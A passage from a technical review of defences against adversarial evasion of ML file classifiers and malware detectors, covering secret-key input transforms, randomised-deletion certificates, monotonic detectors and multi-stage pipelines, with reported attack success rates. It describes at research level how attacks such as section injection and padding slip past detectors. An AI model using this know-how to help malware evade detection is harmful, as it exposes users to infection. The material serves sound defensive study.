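Researchers had been scrambling images with secret keys for several years. *An Overview of Compressible and Learnable Image Transformation with Secret Key* (2022) explains that attacks fail as long as the key stays secret, because an attacker learns nothing useful about the model. The 20% attack success rate against Magika suggests that this claim is too strong, because an attacker can learn something useful from models with other keys.

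The first version, by Taran and colleagues, shuffled all the pixels of an image. It worked on small pictures of digits and clothes but destroyed most of the information in harder images. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020) tested it in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* and measured accuracy of 65% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on ImageNet, compared with 95% and 74% for ordinary classifiers.

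AprilPyone and Kiya scrambled the pixels only within small square blocks. Each block stayed in place, so the network could still use the overall shape of an object. They had introduced the idea in *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020). Block size has much the same effect as the number of AES rounds. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 94.5% with blocks 2 pixels wide, 91.8% at 4 pixels, 85.1% at 8 and 76.2% at 16.

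They compared shuffling with two other methods. Bit flipping inverts the brightness of half the values in each block, and the key determines which half. FFX encryption also uses the key to choose half the values, but replaces them using a cipher. With blocks 4 pixels wide, all three methods did well against standard attacks. On ImageNet, they kept accuracy above 72%, and no attack in the main comparison succeeded more than 7% of the time.

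#### Attacks designed for the defence

Researchers had broken most earlier preprocessing defences with attacks designed specifically for them, so AprilPyone and Kiya designed several against their own. In one, the attacker trained a substitute model under another key. In another, the attacker averaged gradients over 30 guessed keys. In a third, the attacker had the model's parameters and tried to work out the key. The attacker started from a random guess, swapped two of its entries at a time, and kept each swap that made the model more accurate on a batch of 128 images.

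These are the results on CIFAR-10 with blocks 4 pixels wide:

| Method | Accuracy on ordinary images | Success with a substitute | Success with 30 guessed keys | Success after estimating the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel shuffling | 91.8% | 5.1% | 1.7% | 3.7% |
| Bit flipping | 93.4% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 77.8% |
| FFX encryption | 92.3% | 6.4% | 5.2% | 3.3% |

Bit flipping failed against trial and error, probably because each correct entry in the key, on its own, made the model slightly more accurate, so an attacker could improve the guess a little at a time. AprilPyone and Kiya point out that this attack requires the model's parameters, which is why a provider should protect them even when the key is stored elsewhere.

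The number of possible keys was a poor guide to security. Bit flipping has about 32 trillion keys at a width of 4 pixels, and a standard gradient attack succeeded 4.6% of the time. At 16 pixels the number of keys has 230 digits, but the same attack succeeded 99% of the time with the wrong key. Any defence that relies mainly on how many keys it has, including one based on AES, may therefore be less secure than that number suggests.

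#### How far the image results apply to Gmail

The substitute attack on images was much weaker than the one on Magika. AprilPyone and Kiya describe an attacker who trains one substitute, whereas Nasr and colleagues trained 512, so the image figures of 1.5% to 6.4% are weak evidence of what a large ensemble would achieve. *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted models for Enhancing Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2024) does cite a finding by Tanaka and colleagues that different keys can reduce how well attacks transfer between networks of the same design, but only for some ways of scrambling.

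Another difference is who applies the key. In AprilPyone and Kiya's query attacks, the attacker scrambled the images with their own key before sending them to the model. A model trained under a different key produces mostly meaningless outputs for such images, so the attacks unsurprisingly rarely worked. Gmail scrambles every incoming file with the right key, so its responses carry information about the model. *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020), from the same research group, notes that attackers can query a keyed model without knowing the key. It proposes having several models with different keys vote on each image. For Magika, that would multiply the time spent on every file by the number of models.

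The people who designed the defences also ran all of these tests. The same is true of the test on Magika, though several of its authors, including Nicholas Carlini, have spent years breaking other people's defences and already had a strong ensemble attack from their earlier experiments. Preprocessing defences have fared badly when outsiders attacked them, so designers' results deserve less weight than results from someone trying to break the defence.

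### How much structure one round hides

One round of AES is worthless as encryption. *A possible intrinsic weakness of AES and other cryptosystems* (2010) lists an attack on five rounds that needs 2,048 encrypted blocks and about a trillion steps. Progress since then has been slow. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) describes how Nasr and Carlini improved the attack on seven rounds with about $100,000 of AI assistance, but the attack is still not practical. With only one round, an attacker who had both the original and scrambled versions of a few blocks could find the key almost at once. ShiftRows and MixColumns involve no secret, so the attacker can undo them when comparing two scrambled blocks. That leaves 256 possibilities to test for each of 16 key bytes, or 4,096 in all.

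Gmail's attackers can't do this because they never see a scrambled block. They see at most whether Gmail accepts and delivers a file. The cipher therefore has to make the network's mistakes hard to predict from outside, but it doesn't have to hide its input from someone who can read its output. Nobody has a theory of how many rounds it takes to make the mistakes hard to predict.

A nearly correct key also helps an attacker more here than in ordinary encryption. With all ten rounds, flipping one bit of a 128-bit key changes practically every scrambled byte. With one round, flipping a bit in the key's first byte changes at most seven of the 16 bytes in each block, three of them by only one bit. A single round therefore only partly solves the problem that defeated the secret offsets. The deployed model is protected mostly by the large number of possible keys. A substitute with a random key has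 a 1 in 256 chance of matching the target in any given key byte, so even an approximate match across the whole key is very unlikely.

Whether the round includes MixColumns also matters. Magika treats bytes as symbols and learns a vector for each, starting from random values. If a scramble replaced every byte using the same table throughout the file, training would attach the vectors to different symbols, and the defence would be no better than retraining with a new random seed. Even without MixColumns, AES does more than this because it uses a different key byte for each of the 16 positions in a block. But each scrambled byte then depends on one original byte and two bytes of key material, which allows at most 65,536 versions of the scramble at each position. With MixColumns, each scrambled byte depends on four original bytes, and the effect of changing one of them also depends on the key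 bytes for all four.

Even a perfect scramble couldn't make two accurate classifiers completely different. If the characters %PDF are the best evidence that a file is a PDF, networks trained under every key will learn to rely on them in scrambled form, and erasing them will make all of those networks less accurate. The key can randomise the rest of each network's behaviour, such as an accidental sensitivity to an unusual combination of bytes in a comment. Attacks on the undefended Magika probably exploited many such accidents, since five bytes were usually enough to fool it. An attacker facing the keyed model has to rely more on altering evidence that every accurate model uses, and in a PDF much of that evidence is in bytes that the attacker can't change without breaking the file.

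## Discarding, normalising and randomly deleting input bytes

Gmail's keyed classifier depends on a key staying secret, but other defences are meant to work even against an attacker who knows every detail of them. They remove the attacker's edits before the classifier reads the file, or limit how much any edit can affect its answer. The most developed of these defences, random deletion, comes with a proof that changing up to a certain number of bytes, typically 137 in its main experiment, cannot change the classifier's answer.

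### Blanking and rewriting

The Kreuk attack puts its misleading bytes outside a program's code, so a defender can overwrite everything except the code with zeros before the detector reads the file. According to earlier research that Lucas and colleagues summarise, this greatly reduces the success of such attacks and keeps accuracy on ordinary files high. It does nothing against attacks that change the code itself. An attacker can also get around it by obscuring which bytes are code, for example by marking a block of filler as executable.

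For the malicious PDF, the equivalent would be to strip out the comments that hold the attacker's 13 bytes. A PDF scanner could do that, but the gating classifier can't because it would first have to know that the file is a PDF. For example, a percent sign starts a comment in a PDF but is the remainder operator in C.

*Normalising* code means rewriting it into a standard form, so that equivalent programs look the same to the detector. Lucas and colleagues report that this works against the IPR attack, which swaps instructions for equivalent ones. For example, on an Intel processor, the instruction that adds one particular register to another can be written as the bytes 1, 216 or 3, 195. If the defender always rewrites it as the version that comes first in numerical order, the detector receives the same bytes whichever version the attacker chose. However, the defender has to know every swap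 the attacker might use. The defender also has to disassemble each program and rewrite it many times before every classification, which Lucas and colleagues think may be too slow in practice.

Normalising fails against Disp, which moves code elsewhere and fills the gap with instructions that do nothing. A defender could try to delete the filler, but the attacker can make it look useful. One way is to use an *opaque predicate*, a condition whose outcome the attacker knows and the defender can't easily work out. For example, a program might test whether n × (n + 1) is even, which is always true, and put the filler in the branch for when it isn't. Another way is to use a condition that is true 99.9% of the time, so the filler occasionally runs. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) notes that recognising such conditions is an NP-hard problem, so no known method solves every case quickly.

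### Hiding a quarter of the code

Hiding random bytes will remove part of an attack even if the defender can't tell which bytes the attacker changed. When Lucas and colleagues masked a random 25% of each program's executable bytes, the success rate of the Disp attack fell from 86% to 65%. But at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the share of ordinary malicious programs that the detector missed rose from 4% to 44%.

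On those figures, masking would reduce total missed malware only if about two-thirds of all malware used Disp. Random hiding is therefore a poor defence if the defender simply adds it to a detector and classifies each file once. RS-Del hides far more of the file, but it trains the detector on what is left and takes a vote over many attempts.

### Voting on shortened copies

RS-Del, short for randomised deletion, classifies a file as follows:

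1. Copy the file and delete each byte with probability p, independently of the others, closing up the gaps.
2. Have the detector classify what remains.
3. Do this 1,000 times and return the label with the most votes.

Randomly deleting input bytes is a form of *randomised smoothing*, which classifies many randomly altered versions of an input and takes a vote among the results. Huang and colleagues applied it to MalConv, which they trained on shortened programs because detectors trained on intact ones tend to do badly on them.

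Huang and colleagues obtained their best results with p = 99.5%, which cuts a 250 KB program to about 1,250 bytes. A detector can still learn from so little, probably because 1,000 such copies together include about 99% of the program's bytes. The researchers also suggest that some signs of malware survive deletion, such as the file's size and how often each byte value occurs, and that others appear in several places.

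#### How the votes give a guarantee

Suppose that a share μ of all possible shortened copies, weighted by their probability, get the winning label, and that an attacker then overwrites r bytes of the file. In a fraction pʳ of cases, the random deletion removes all r of those bytes, leaving exactly what it would have left of the original file. At most 1 − μ of the original votes went to other labels. In the worst case, all of those dissenting votes belong to copies that the attack doesn't affect, and every copy it does affect now votes for another label. The original label still keeps at least

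pʳ − (1 − μ)

of the vote. It is safe if this is no less than a threshold ν, which is one half at the default settings. The largest r that meets this condition is the *certified radius*:

r = ⌊log(1 + ν − μ) / log p⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. Huang and colleagues proved that the same radius holds for any mixture of overwritten, inserted and deleted bytes.

If p = 0.995 and the classifier labels 98% of a program's shortened copies as malware, then 1 + ν − μ is 0.52. Since log 0.52 / log 0.995 is 130.5, no change to 130 bytes or fewer can alter the verdict. The limit is 21 bytes if only 60% of the copies are labelled malware, and 138 if all of them are, which is the most this method can certify without deleting more bytes.

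A file has too many possible shortened copies to calculate μ exactly, so the method makes another 4,000 copies and uses them to find a lower bound on μ with 95% confidence. The certificate therefore has a 5% chance of being wrong. Even if the classifier gives all 4,000 copies the same label, the bound is about 99.93%, which gives a radius of 137.

#### Accuracy, radius and cost

Huang and colleagues used two sets of Windows programs. Sleipnir2 combines public malware with harmless programs from a Windows installation. VTFeed comes from two weeks of submissions to VirusTotal.

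| Programs | Share of bytes deleted | Accuracy on unaltered files | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | None | 98.9% | – |
| Sleipnir2 | 97% | 97.4% | 22 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes |
| VTFeed | None | 98.9% | – |
| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 22 bytes |
| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 bytes |

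With 99.5% deletion, the detector correctly classified 91% of the Sleipnir2 programs with a certified radius of at least 128 bytes. The median radius was 137 bytes, the highest possible with 4,000 copies, so the vote must have been nearly unanimous for at least half of the programs. A better detector could therefore raise the median only by working with more bytes deleted.

A radius of 68 bytes reduced accuracy by 12 percentage points on VTFeed, compared with less than one on Sleipnir2. VTFeed is probably the better guide to what a security company would see, because its files came from a live stream of submissions.

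Voting is slow. For a 1 MB program at 99% deletion, 1,000 votes took about 8.8 seconds on a desktop computer. Nearly all of that time went on making the copies with unoptimised software, while classifying them took 0.04 seconds on a graphics card. Certifying the 13,904 test programs in Sleipnir2 at 95% deletion took 65 hours, compared with five minutes to classify them once with the ordinary detector. A provider could skip the extra 4,000 copies in daily use, however, because the vote protects a file whether or not anyone calculates its radius.

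The defender can also choose which errors to guard against. Attackers rarely want a harmless program flagged as malware, so Huang and colleagues lowered the share of votes needed to call a program malicious. At a threshold of 5%, the median radius rose from 137 to 578 bytes for malware and fell to 10 bytes for harmless programs, while the error rates barely changed.

Another improvement is to delete more from long inputs than from short ones. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) did this for text and increased the median number of texts covered by a certificate by up to 30 orders of magnitude. The improvement is smaller than that figure suggests, because each extra edit multiplies the number of possible texts. If each word could be replaced by any of 30,000 others, seven more edits would be enough to produce the increase. The method would help Magika little, since Magika reads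 1,536 bytes from all but the shortest files and its inputs therefore hardly vary in length.

### Insertions and overwritten bytes

Older certificates for this kind of data use the *Hamming distance*, the number of positions at which two sequences of the same length differ, so they cover only overwritten bytes. RS-Del uses the *edit distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and overwrites needed to turn one sequence into the other.

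The difference between Hamming distance and edit distance matters for any classifier that reads a fixed window. If an attacker inserts one byte at the front of a file, the bytes in Magika's first window shift by one place and the last one drops out. All 512 positions may then hold different values, so the Hamming distance can be 512. The edit distance within that window is at most two, counting one insertion and one deletion.

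Random deletion can handle insertions because deleting an inserted byte closes the gap and leaves no trace of it. Masking replaces a byte with a blank, so even when it hides an inserted byte, the bytes after it stay out of position. In the example with 98% agreement, the same reasoning gives a radius of 134 for an attacker who only inserts bytes, slightly more than the 130 for one who overwrites them.

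Huang and colleagues also compared deletion with masking when attackers could only overwrite bytes, which is the case masking was designed for. Deletion still certified more programs at every radius when both methods hid the same share of the file. Training with deletion was also about five times as fast, because the detector had much less input to process.

### Attacks that exceed the radius

Huang and colleagues then ran published attacks on the detector with its deletion rate set to 97%, at which no radius can exceed 22 bytes. The Slack attack fills unused gaps in a program with misleading bytes, GAMMA appends whole sections taken from harmless programs, and HDOS and HField change only unimportant parts of the headers.

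| Attack | Median size of the change | Success on Sleipnir2, before and after | Success on VTFeed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HField | 17 bytes | 0.6%, 0% | 1.0%, 0% |
| HDOS | 58 bytes | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Disp | 17.2 KB | 74%, 57% | 94%, 75% |
| Slack | 34.7 KB | 58%, 85% | 96%, 44% |
| GAMMA | 2.1 MB | 99%, 54% | 76%, 100% |

For these detectors, the certificate rules out attacks that posed little threat, since attacks small enough for it to cover hardly ever fooled the undefended detector. The effective attacks changed at least 17,000 bytes, over 100 times the best practical certified radius.

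The 54% for GAMMA is also too optimistic. When Huang and colleagues prepared the attack on the undefended detector and sent the files to the defended one, 99.6% got through. GAMMA changes what a random sample of the file looks like. If an attacker adds 2.1 MB of harmless content to a 250 KB program, nearly nine in ten of the bytes left after random deletion come from the harmless content. Random deletion did help against other transferred attacks. Disp succeeded less than 1% of the time and Slack less than 3%.

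### Guarantees that don't count bytes

A different kind of guarantee limits the types of changes an attacker can make to a file, rather than the amount. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) starts from the observation that adding things to a finished program is easier than removing them. For example, off-the-shelf tools can add a section, but removing an imported function usually requires the source code.

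They therefore choose features that an attacker can only increase, such as the number of sections or imported functions. They combine these with a *monotonic* classifier, whose malware score never falls when a feature rises, so an attacker can't bring a program's score below the alarm threshold by adding content. Proportions are unsuitable because an attacker can lower the share of one byte value by adding others.

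Gimenez and colleagues tested several detectors against eight attacks on 200 malicious programs, allowing one minute per attack. They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen malicious program a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. EMBER is a standard set of 2,381 features.

| Detector | AUC | Programs that resisted all eight attacks |
|---|---|---|
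| EMBER features, ordinary decision trees | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| EMBER features, monotonic decision trees | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| 40 chosen features, ordinary decision trees | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| 40 chosen features, monotonic decision trees | 76.2% | 100% |
| ERDALT | 93.0% | 96.0% |

Only the monotonic trees with the 40 chosen features have a guarantee. Making the trees monotonic lowered AUC by 16 points, yet ordinary trees with the same features already resisted attacks 99% of the time. The guarantee also depends on assumptions about what attackers can't do. Someone who wrote the malware has the source code and can remove an import, although Gimenez and colleagues point out that people who rent malware may not have the source code.

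ERDALT, the other proposal, learns suitable features from examples of attacks. If attackers replace one Windows function with a near-equivalent, ERDALT can learn to count the two together, so the swap has no effect. Its protection is limited by the examples it learns from, and it has no guarantee against new attacks. Adversarial training with the same examples did about as well, resisting attacks roughly 95% of the time without lowering AUC.

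The more recent certificate in *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) needs more caution. The method takes a program's EMBER features, blanks some of them, adds noise to a tenth of the rest, and has the detector vote on 50 such altered copies. It then calculates a radius with a formula from work on images, but the proof of that formula assumes noise on every input number. Most features receive no noise in any given copy, so the proof doesn't cover this method. The radius also measures distance between feature lists. In the paper's worked example it is 0.23, and adding a single byte to a program would exceed that if one of the features is the file's size in bytes.

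Their tests don't settle the matter either. A tool that rewrites programs automatically hardly affected even the undefended detector, which still caught 99.8% of the rewritten malware. The defended detector did much better only when Giri and colleagues also added random noise to the features. With noise in 40% of the feature groups, the undefended detector caught 84% of the rewritten malware and the defended one 99.6%. An attacker who knew about the defence would choose changes to fool it, and we can't infer much from random noise about how well those changes would work.

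### A cheaper filter

Voting 1,000 times is not feasible for many providers. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (Chaudhary and Doppalpudi, 2025) proposes a filter that increases computation by only 76%. *Bit-depth reduction* rounds each feature to fewer possible values. With 4 bits, for example, every value from 137 to 151 becomes 144, so changes within that range disappear. The filter rounds more coarsely when the detector's prediction is uncertain, which is measured by running the network ten times with random parts switched off. It also sends programs with uncertain predictions to a second classifier that uses simpler features.

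The average success rate of five attacks fell from 72.3% to 34.4%, while accuracy on ordinary files fell only from 91.4% to 91.0%. These attacks changed the extracted features, and most did not have to produce a working program.

Chaudhary and Doppalpudi tested an attacker who knew about the defence. Rounding makes gradients useless because a slight change to a feature usually has no effect. Their attacker therefore calculated gradients as if there were no rounding and averaged them over the random runs. This attack used only 38 queries on average and succeeded 31.5% of the time, while a standard attack that ignored the defence succeeded 37.2% of the time. An attacker with more knowledge should do at least as well as one with less, so the informed attack was probably too weak to show how robust the filter is.

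The failure of earlier defences is another reason for doubt. Huang and colleagues recall that researchers broke six of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 before the conference took place, and another 13 soon afterwards. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi also report, oddly, that adversarial training makes classification ten times slower, although it normally changes only a network's parameters and not the time it takes to run.

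Rounding would probably do little to protect Magika, because it removes small changes in value and an attacker who overwrites a byte can pick any of the other 255 values.

### What a certificate could mean for Magika

None of these studies tested a file-type classifier, so what follows is inference from the formula and from what Nasr and colleagues found about Magika. A certificate seems better suited to the attack on Magika than to the attacks on malware detectors, because the 13 bytes used against Magika are well within the radii that RS-Del can certify.

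The difficulty is that Magika reads so little. The radius depends on the share of bytes deleted, whatever the length of the input. MalConv can lose 99.5% of a large program and still have over 1,000 bytes to work with. Magika starts with 1,536. The table shows how much a defender would have to delete to certify a given number of edits, assuming that the votes are unanimous:

| Edits to withstand | Minimum share deleted | Average number of bytes left |
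|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.1% | 199 |
| 13 | 94.8% | 80 |
| 50 | 98.6% | 21 |
| 464 | 99.85% | 2 |

With 80 bytes left, the five characters %PDF- would survive together in about one copy in 2.6 million, so the classifier would have to recognise a PDF mostly from how often different bytes occur. That may be enough to tell a PDF from a JavaScript file, but Word documents are ZIP archives, so 80 random bytes from a Word document could look much like 80 from another ZIP archive. The classifier clearly could not withstand changes to all 464 bytes that an attacker controls at the start of a PDF.

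A classifier that read the whole file would have more bytes left after deletion. Deleting 99.5% of a 2 MB PDF leaves 10,000 bytes and still allows a radius of up to 138. But Magika's developers chose small windows for speed, and voting adds computation. If each vote took as long as a normal classification, 1,000 votes per file would keep 950,000 processors busy instead of Magika's current 950. Shorter inputs would reduce that number, but probably not enough to make voting practical.

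Having 113 types also makes certificates harder to get, because the formula requires the winning label to keep at least half of the votes after the attack. If 45% of the copies vote for PDF and no other type gets more than 3%, PDF wins easily but receives no certificate. The provider could ease this problem by counting votes for scanners instead of types. Word and Excel votes would then count together if both types go to the same Office scanner, and the certificate would cover the choice of scanner, which is what matters for security.

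Insertions would still use up the radius quickly. A 400-byte comment added near the front of a PDF pushes about 400 of the original bytes out of the first window and moves the middle window by about 200 bytes. Counted on the bytes Magika reads, that is hundreds of edits, and the attacker has not yet chosen any misleading bytes.

Both kinds of guarantee are better suited to a gate that only decides whether a file needs further examination, because attackers want just one of its two answers. The provider could lower the share of votes needed to send a file on, as Huang and colleagues did for malware, or use a monotonic score, which added content can't reduce. It would then be easier to trigger unnecessary scans of harmless files, which would waste processor time but wouldn't let malware through.

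## How the gate's settings affect the whole pipeline

Hardening a gating classifier changes how often it errs. A provider cares more about how much malware gets past the whole pipeline, which also depends on the scanners behind the classifier. Let m be the probability that the gate misroutes a malicious file. If the wrong scanner misses the file with probability w, and the right one misses it with probability r, then

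P(evasion) = m × w + (1 − m) × r.

Nasr and colleagues give no miss rates for Gmail's scanners, so this example uses invented ones. The wrong scanner misses 80% of malicious PDFs, and the PDF scanner misses 10%. With m = 0.9, about the rate against the undefended Magika, the probability of evasion is 0.72 + 0.01, or 73%. With m = 0.2, about the rate against the keyed classifier, it is 0.16 + 0.08, or 24%. The two values of m come from different tests with different byte budgets, so the fall from 73% to 24% is only an illustration.

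Halving the PDF scanner's miss rate to 5% would lower evasion only from 73% to 72.5% when m = 0.9, because so few altered PDFs reach that scanner. When m = 0.2, the same improvement would lower evasion from 24% to 20%. Nasr and colleagues wanted the gate to stop being the weakest part of the system. One way to check this is to compare the evasion that misrouting adds, m × (w − r), with the 10% of files that the PDF scanner would miss anyway. With these miss rates, misrouting adds more than 10% unless m is below about 0.14, so a gate with m = 0.2 would still be the weaker part.

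If the gate decides whether any detector examines the file, w is 1. Evasion is then 91% at m = 0.9 and 28% at m = 0.2.

These sums assume that w and r stay the same whatever the attacker does to the file. An attacker could raise r by also hiding the malicious code from the PDF scanner, or raise w by aiming for the label whose scanner is worst at finding PDF malware. Altering a file can also make it easier to catch, since a later stage may recognise traces of the alteration. Only tests on a whole pipeline can measure these effects, and security companies publish little about their pipelines.

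### A pipeline with two thresholds

Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, built an open pipeline called OBELISK to study the question. It examines Windows programs in up to three stages:

1. *Signatures.* OBELISK compares the program with 236 malware signatures and with a list of 2,648 Windows system files. A match settles the matter.
2. *A static model.* Decision trees estimate the probability p that the program is malware from its EMBER features, without running it.
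3. *Behavioural analysis.* An emulator imitates Windows while the program runs, and a neural network called Nebula classifies the record of what the program did.

The static model is the gate to behavioural analysis. A small number, δ, sets its two thresholds. OBELISK passes the program as harmless if p is at most δ, blocks it as malware if p is at least 1 − δ, and otherwise sends it to the emulator.

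With δ = 0.037, the static model passes a program with p = 0.02 and labels one with p = 0.98 as malware, while one with p = 0.30 goes on to the emulator. With δ = 0.0001, all three go on to the emulator. Raising δ therefore widens the range of p in which the static model decides alone, so fewer programs reach the emulator.

Ponte and colleagues tried 12 values of δ between 0.0001 and 0.037 in each of three versions of OBELISK, which makes 36 configurations. The 37th was an unfiltered version with a single threshold, in which the static model can raise an alarm but can't clear a program. The versions also differ in their training data:

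| Version | Can the static model clear a program? | Programs used to train the static model | Reports used to train Nebula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | No | 100,212 | 67,611 |
| OBV1 | Yes | 100,212 | 67,611 |
| OBV2 | Yes | 79,319 | 67,611 |
| OBV3 | Yes | 79,319 | 3,373 to 59,461 |

OBV2 trains the static model only on programs that the signatures don't settle. OBV3 does the same and also trains Nebula only on programs that fall between the two thresholds, so Nebula's training set shrinks as δ grows.

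### What filtering saves

A two-stage system takes, on average,

time per file = time in the gate + share forwarded × time in the next stage.

In OBELISK the second term dominates, because extracting a program's static features takes about 0.26 seconds and emulating it takes about 8.1. The unfiltered version needed more than four seconds per program on average, roughly ten times as long as the others. It stopped most malware early but had to emulate almost every harmless program, which made up just over half of the test set. Real traffic contains a much larger share of harmless files, so the average there would probably be closer to eight seconds.

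Filtering saves even more time in training. Every version that trained Nebula on the full set of reports took at least 100 hours to prepare. OBV3 with the largest δ needed only 3,373 reports, or less than eight hours of emulation at 8.1 seconds each. It still caught about 96% of malware with a false alarm rate of about 1%, nearly matching the best configuration.

Across the filtered versions, detection of ordinary malware fell as δ shrank and more programs were emulated, because Nebula is less accurate than the static model that forwards programs to it. Forwarding uncertain files is useful only if the next stage can resolve the uncertainty. *Don't Trust Us* (2026), a study of Android apps, found a similar problem in a pipeline that defers uncertain apps to a sandbox. Automated runs detected very little of the deferred malware, but when the apps were operated by hand, the sandbox flagged 80%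 of the samples as malicious or suspicious. Apps that look ambiguous from the outside may be the ones that act maliciously only after a user taps something.

### What filtering gives the attacker

Ponte and colleagues tested every configuration against four attackers, who knew only the signatures, only the static model, both, or neither. None knew δ or had a copy of Nebula. Attackers without the static model practised on a public one trained on similar features. The researchers consider it realistic that attackers could obtain the signatures and static model, because security products often install both on customers' computers and run behavioural analysis in the cloud.

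Each attacker altered the same 700 malicious programs, 100 from each of seven families. One method, GAMMA, added sections copied from harmless programs, and another added up to 1.5 KB to the end of the file. An attacker could try up to 500 versions of each program against the practice model. Ponte and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any method got the program through, which is sensible because a real attacker would send the version that works.

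The unfiltered version was generally the most robust, although others tied with it against the attacker who knew only the static model. OBV3 was the least robust. With δ = 0.037, an attacker only has to push p below 3.7% to keep the program from reaching any later stage. Ponte and colleagues found that many attacks on OBV3 succeeded this way, by fooling the static model alone.

A smaller δ makes it harder for an attacker to get the static model to clear malware, since the attacker may have to push p, the model's estimated probability of malware, below 0.01%. But the most robust settings were in the middle of the range, at a δ of 0.003 to 0.005, probably because δ sets the thresholds for both clearing and blocking programs. With δ = 0.0001, OBELISK doesn't block a program that the static model rates 99.9% likely to be malware, but sends it to Nebula, which may clear it. A provider could avoid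 this by setting the thresholds separately, so that the static model clears a program only on overwhelming evidence but blocks one on ordinary evidence. The unfiltered version is the extreme case, because its static model can't clear anything. Ponte and colleagues didn't test versions in between.

Training on less data also weakened the pipeline. In OBV3 with the largest δ, Nebula stopped virtually none of the attacks that reached it. In an earlier paper from the same group, *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) reported that a model trained only on programs that signatures miss was more robust than one trained on everything. But they compared a pipeline with signatures to a model without them, so the signatures could account for the difference. All the OBELISK versions have signatures, which makes them a fairer test of how the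 training data affects robustness.

For a provider with no overriding constraint, the researchers recommend OBV3 with δ = 0.003, which on average caught more than 90% as many attacks as the unfiltered version. They recommend the unfiltered version only where users can wait several seconds per file.

#### Attacks that nobody tried

The attackers in these tests optimised their programs to fool only the early stages, then submitted the results to the complete pipeline, because querying the whole pipeline would mean waiting for the emulator every time. At 8.1 seconds per query, 500 queries for one program take about 68 minutes. Unless many copies run in parallel, 700 programs would take more than a month, and repeating that for 37 configurations would take over three years. A criminal with one program to deliver needs only the 68 minutes, so the delay is a much greater obstacle for researchers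 than for real attackers.

Ponte and colleagues acknowledge that the reported robustness is therefore an upper limit. They also didn't attack the behavioural stage, because they found no stable public tools for doing so. Nor did they measure the effect of *packing*, in which malware authors compress or encrypt a program so that its code appears only when it runs. The comparison between versions is more reliable than any single percentage, because every version faced the same kinds of attack.

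### Signatures work best when attackers can't read them

In the unfiltered version, signatures stopped about 75% of attacks when the attacker didn't know them and about 25% when the attacker did. Knowing the static model barely changed these rates, so the first stage still stopped about three-quarters of the altered programs from an attacker who had stolen only that model.

The 25% is probably close to what the signatures would have caught without any attack. The signatures correctly classified about 13% of the ordinary test set. Nearly all of those programs must have been malware, because the list of harmless files covered only Windows files that the researchers had kept out of the test. Malware made up about 47% of the test set, so the signatures recognised roughly 28% of it. Neither GAMMA nor padding removes the patterns that the signatures match.

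The other 50 percentage points seem to come from traces that the attack added. In one case from the 2025 study, GAMMA copied a fragment of a harmless program that sends usage data to its maker, and the fragment triggered a rule about strings typical of malware. The rule exempts the original program, but the fragment alone didn't meet the conditions for the exemption. As a result, adding 30 or 50 sections made the altered malware easier to catch than adding 10 or 20.

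An attacker who has the signatures can check for such accidents before sending anything. An attacker without them could instead copy only from Windows's own files, which never set off a signature in the OBELISK tests. But in the 2025 study, Windows content tended to fool the static models less often, because the files are smaller and so add less harmless material.

Keeping signatures secret is similar to keeping the key in Gmail's classifier secret, but signatures are harder to protect if every customer's computer has a copy. Gmail can keep its key on its own servers.

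Signatures also have a fixed rate of false alarms, since a rule either matches or doesn't. The 2025 study used about 2,700 public rules, which together flagged 0.96% of harmless programs in one test set. If a provider accepts a total false alarm rate of 1%, the models behind the signatures may add only 0.04 percentage points. For OBELISK, Ponte and colleagues discarded every rule that flagged a harmless program in the training data, leaving only 236.

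### Stopping only at an alarm

Ponte, Trizna and colleagues (2024) had earlier built SLIFER, a pipeline that runs signature matching, MalConv, decision trees with EMBER features, and Nebula, in that order, and stops at the first alarm. A program passes only if no stage flags it.

The researchers used GAMMA to alter malicious programs until the decision trees no longer recognised them, then submitted them to the whole pipeline. They also removed one stage at a time:

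| Pipeline | Caught after section injection | Caught after padding |
|---|---|---|
| All stages | 86% | 87% |
| Without Nebula | 76% | 80% |
| Without signatures | 71% | 77% |

All of these programs had fooled the decision trees, so the catches came from the other stages. If the trees had been able to clear programs, as the static model in OBELISK can, some of those programs would have left the pipeline before reaching Nebula. As in OBELISK, signatures contributed more than behavioural analysis. However, some signature rules ignore files above a certain size to limit false alarms, and the padding attack disabled them by making the file bigger.

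SLIFER took about 0.2 seconds on average to analyse malware and 6.3 seconds to analyse a harmless program. Without Nebula, harmless programs took 0.34 seconds. On the larger of two test sets, adding Nebula raised detection of ordinary malware only from 88% to 89%. It helped mostly against altered programs, so a provider that tested only with ordinary malware might well remove it.

When any stage can raise an alarm, the pipeline also accumulates false alarms from every stage. On the larger test set, signatures wrongly flagged 0.9% of harmless programs, MalConv 4.8%, the trees 0.3% and Nebula 0.8%. These rates add up to 6.8%, close to the whole pipeline's 6.4%. MalConv accounts for most of the total, so the false alarms from adding a poor detector can outweigh the security it adds.

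#### When a stage crashes

A pipeline also needs a rule for files that a stage can't analyse. The emulator failed on 45% of the programs in the larger test set when Nebula ran alone. When a stage fails, SLIFER skips it and passes the program unless another stage flags it. Treating failures as malware would have raised the false alarm rate from 6.4% to 26%, which few providers would accept.

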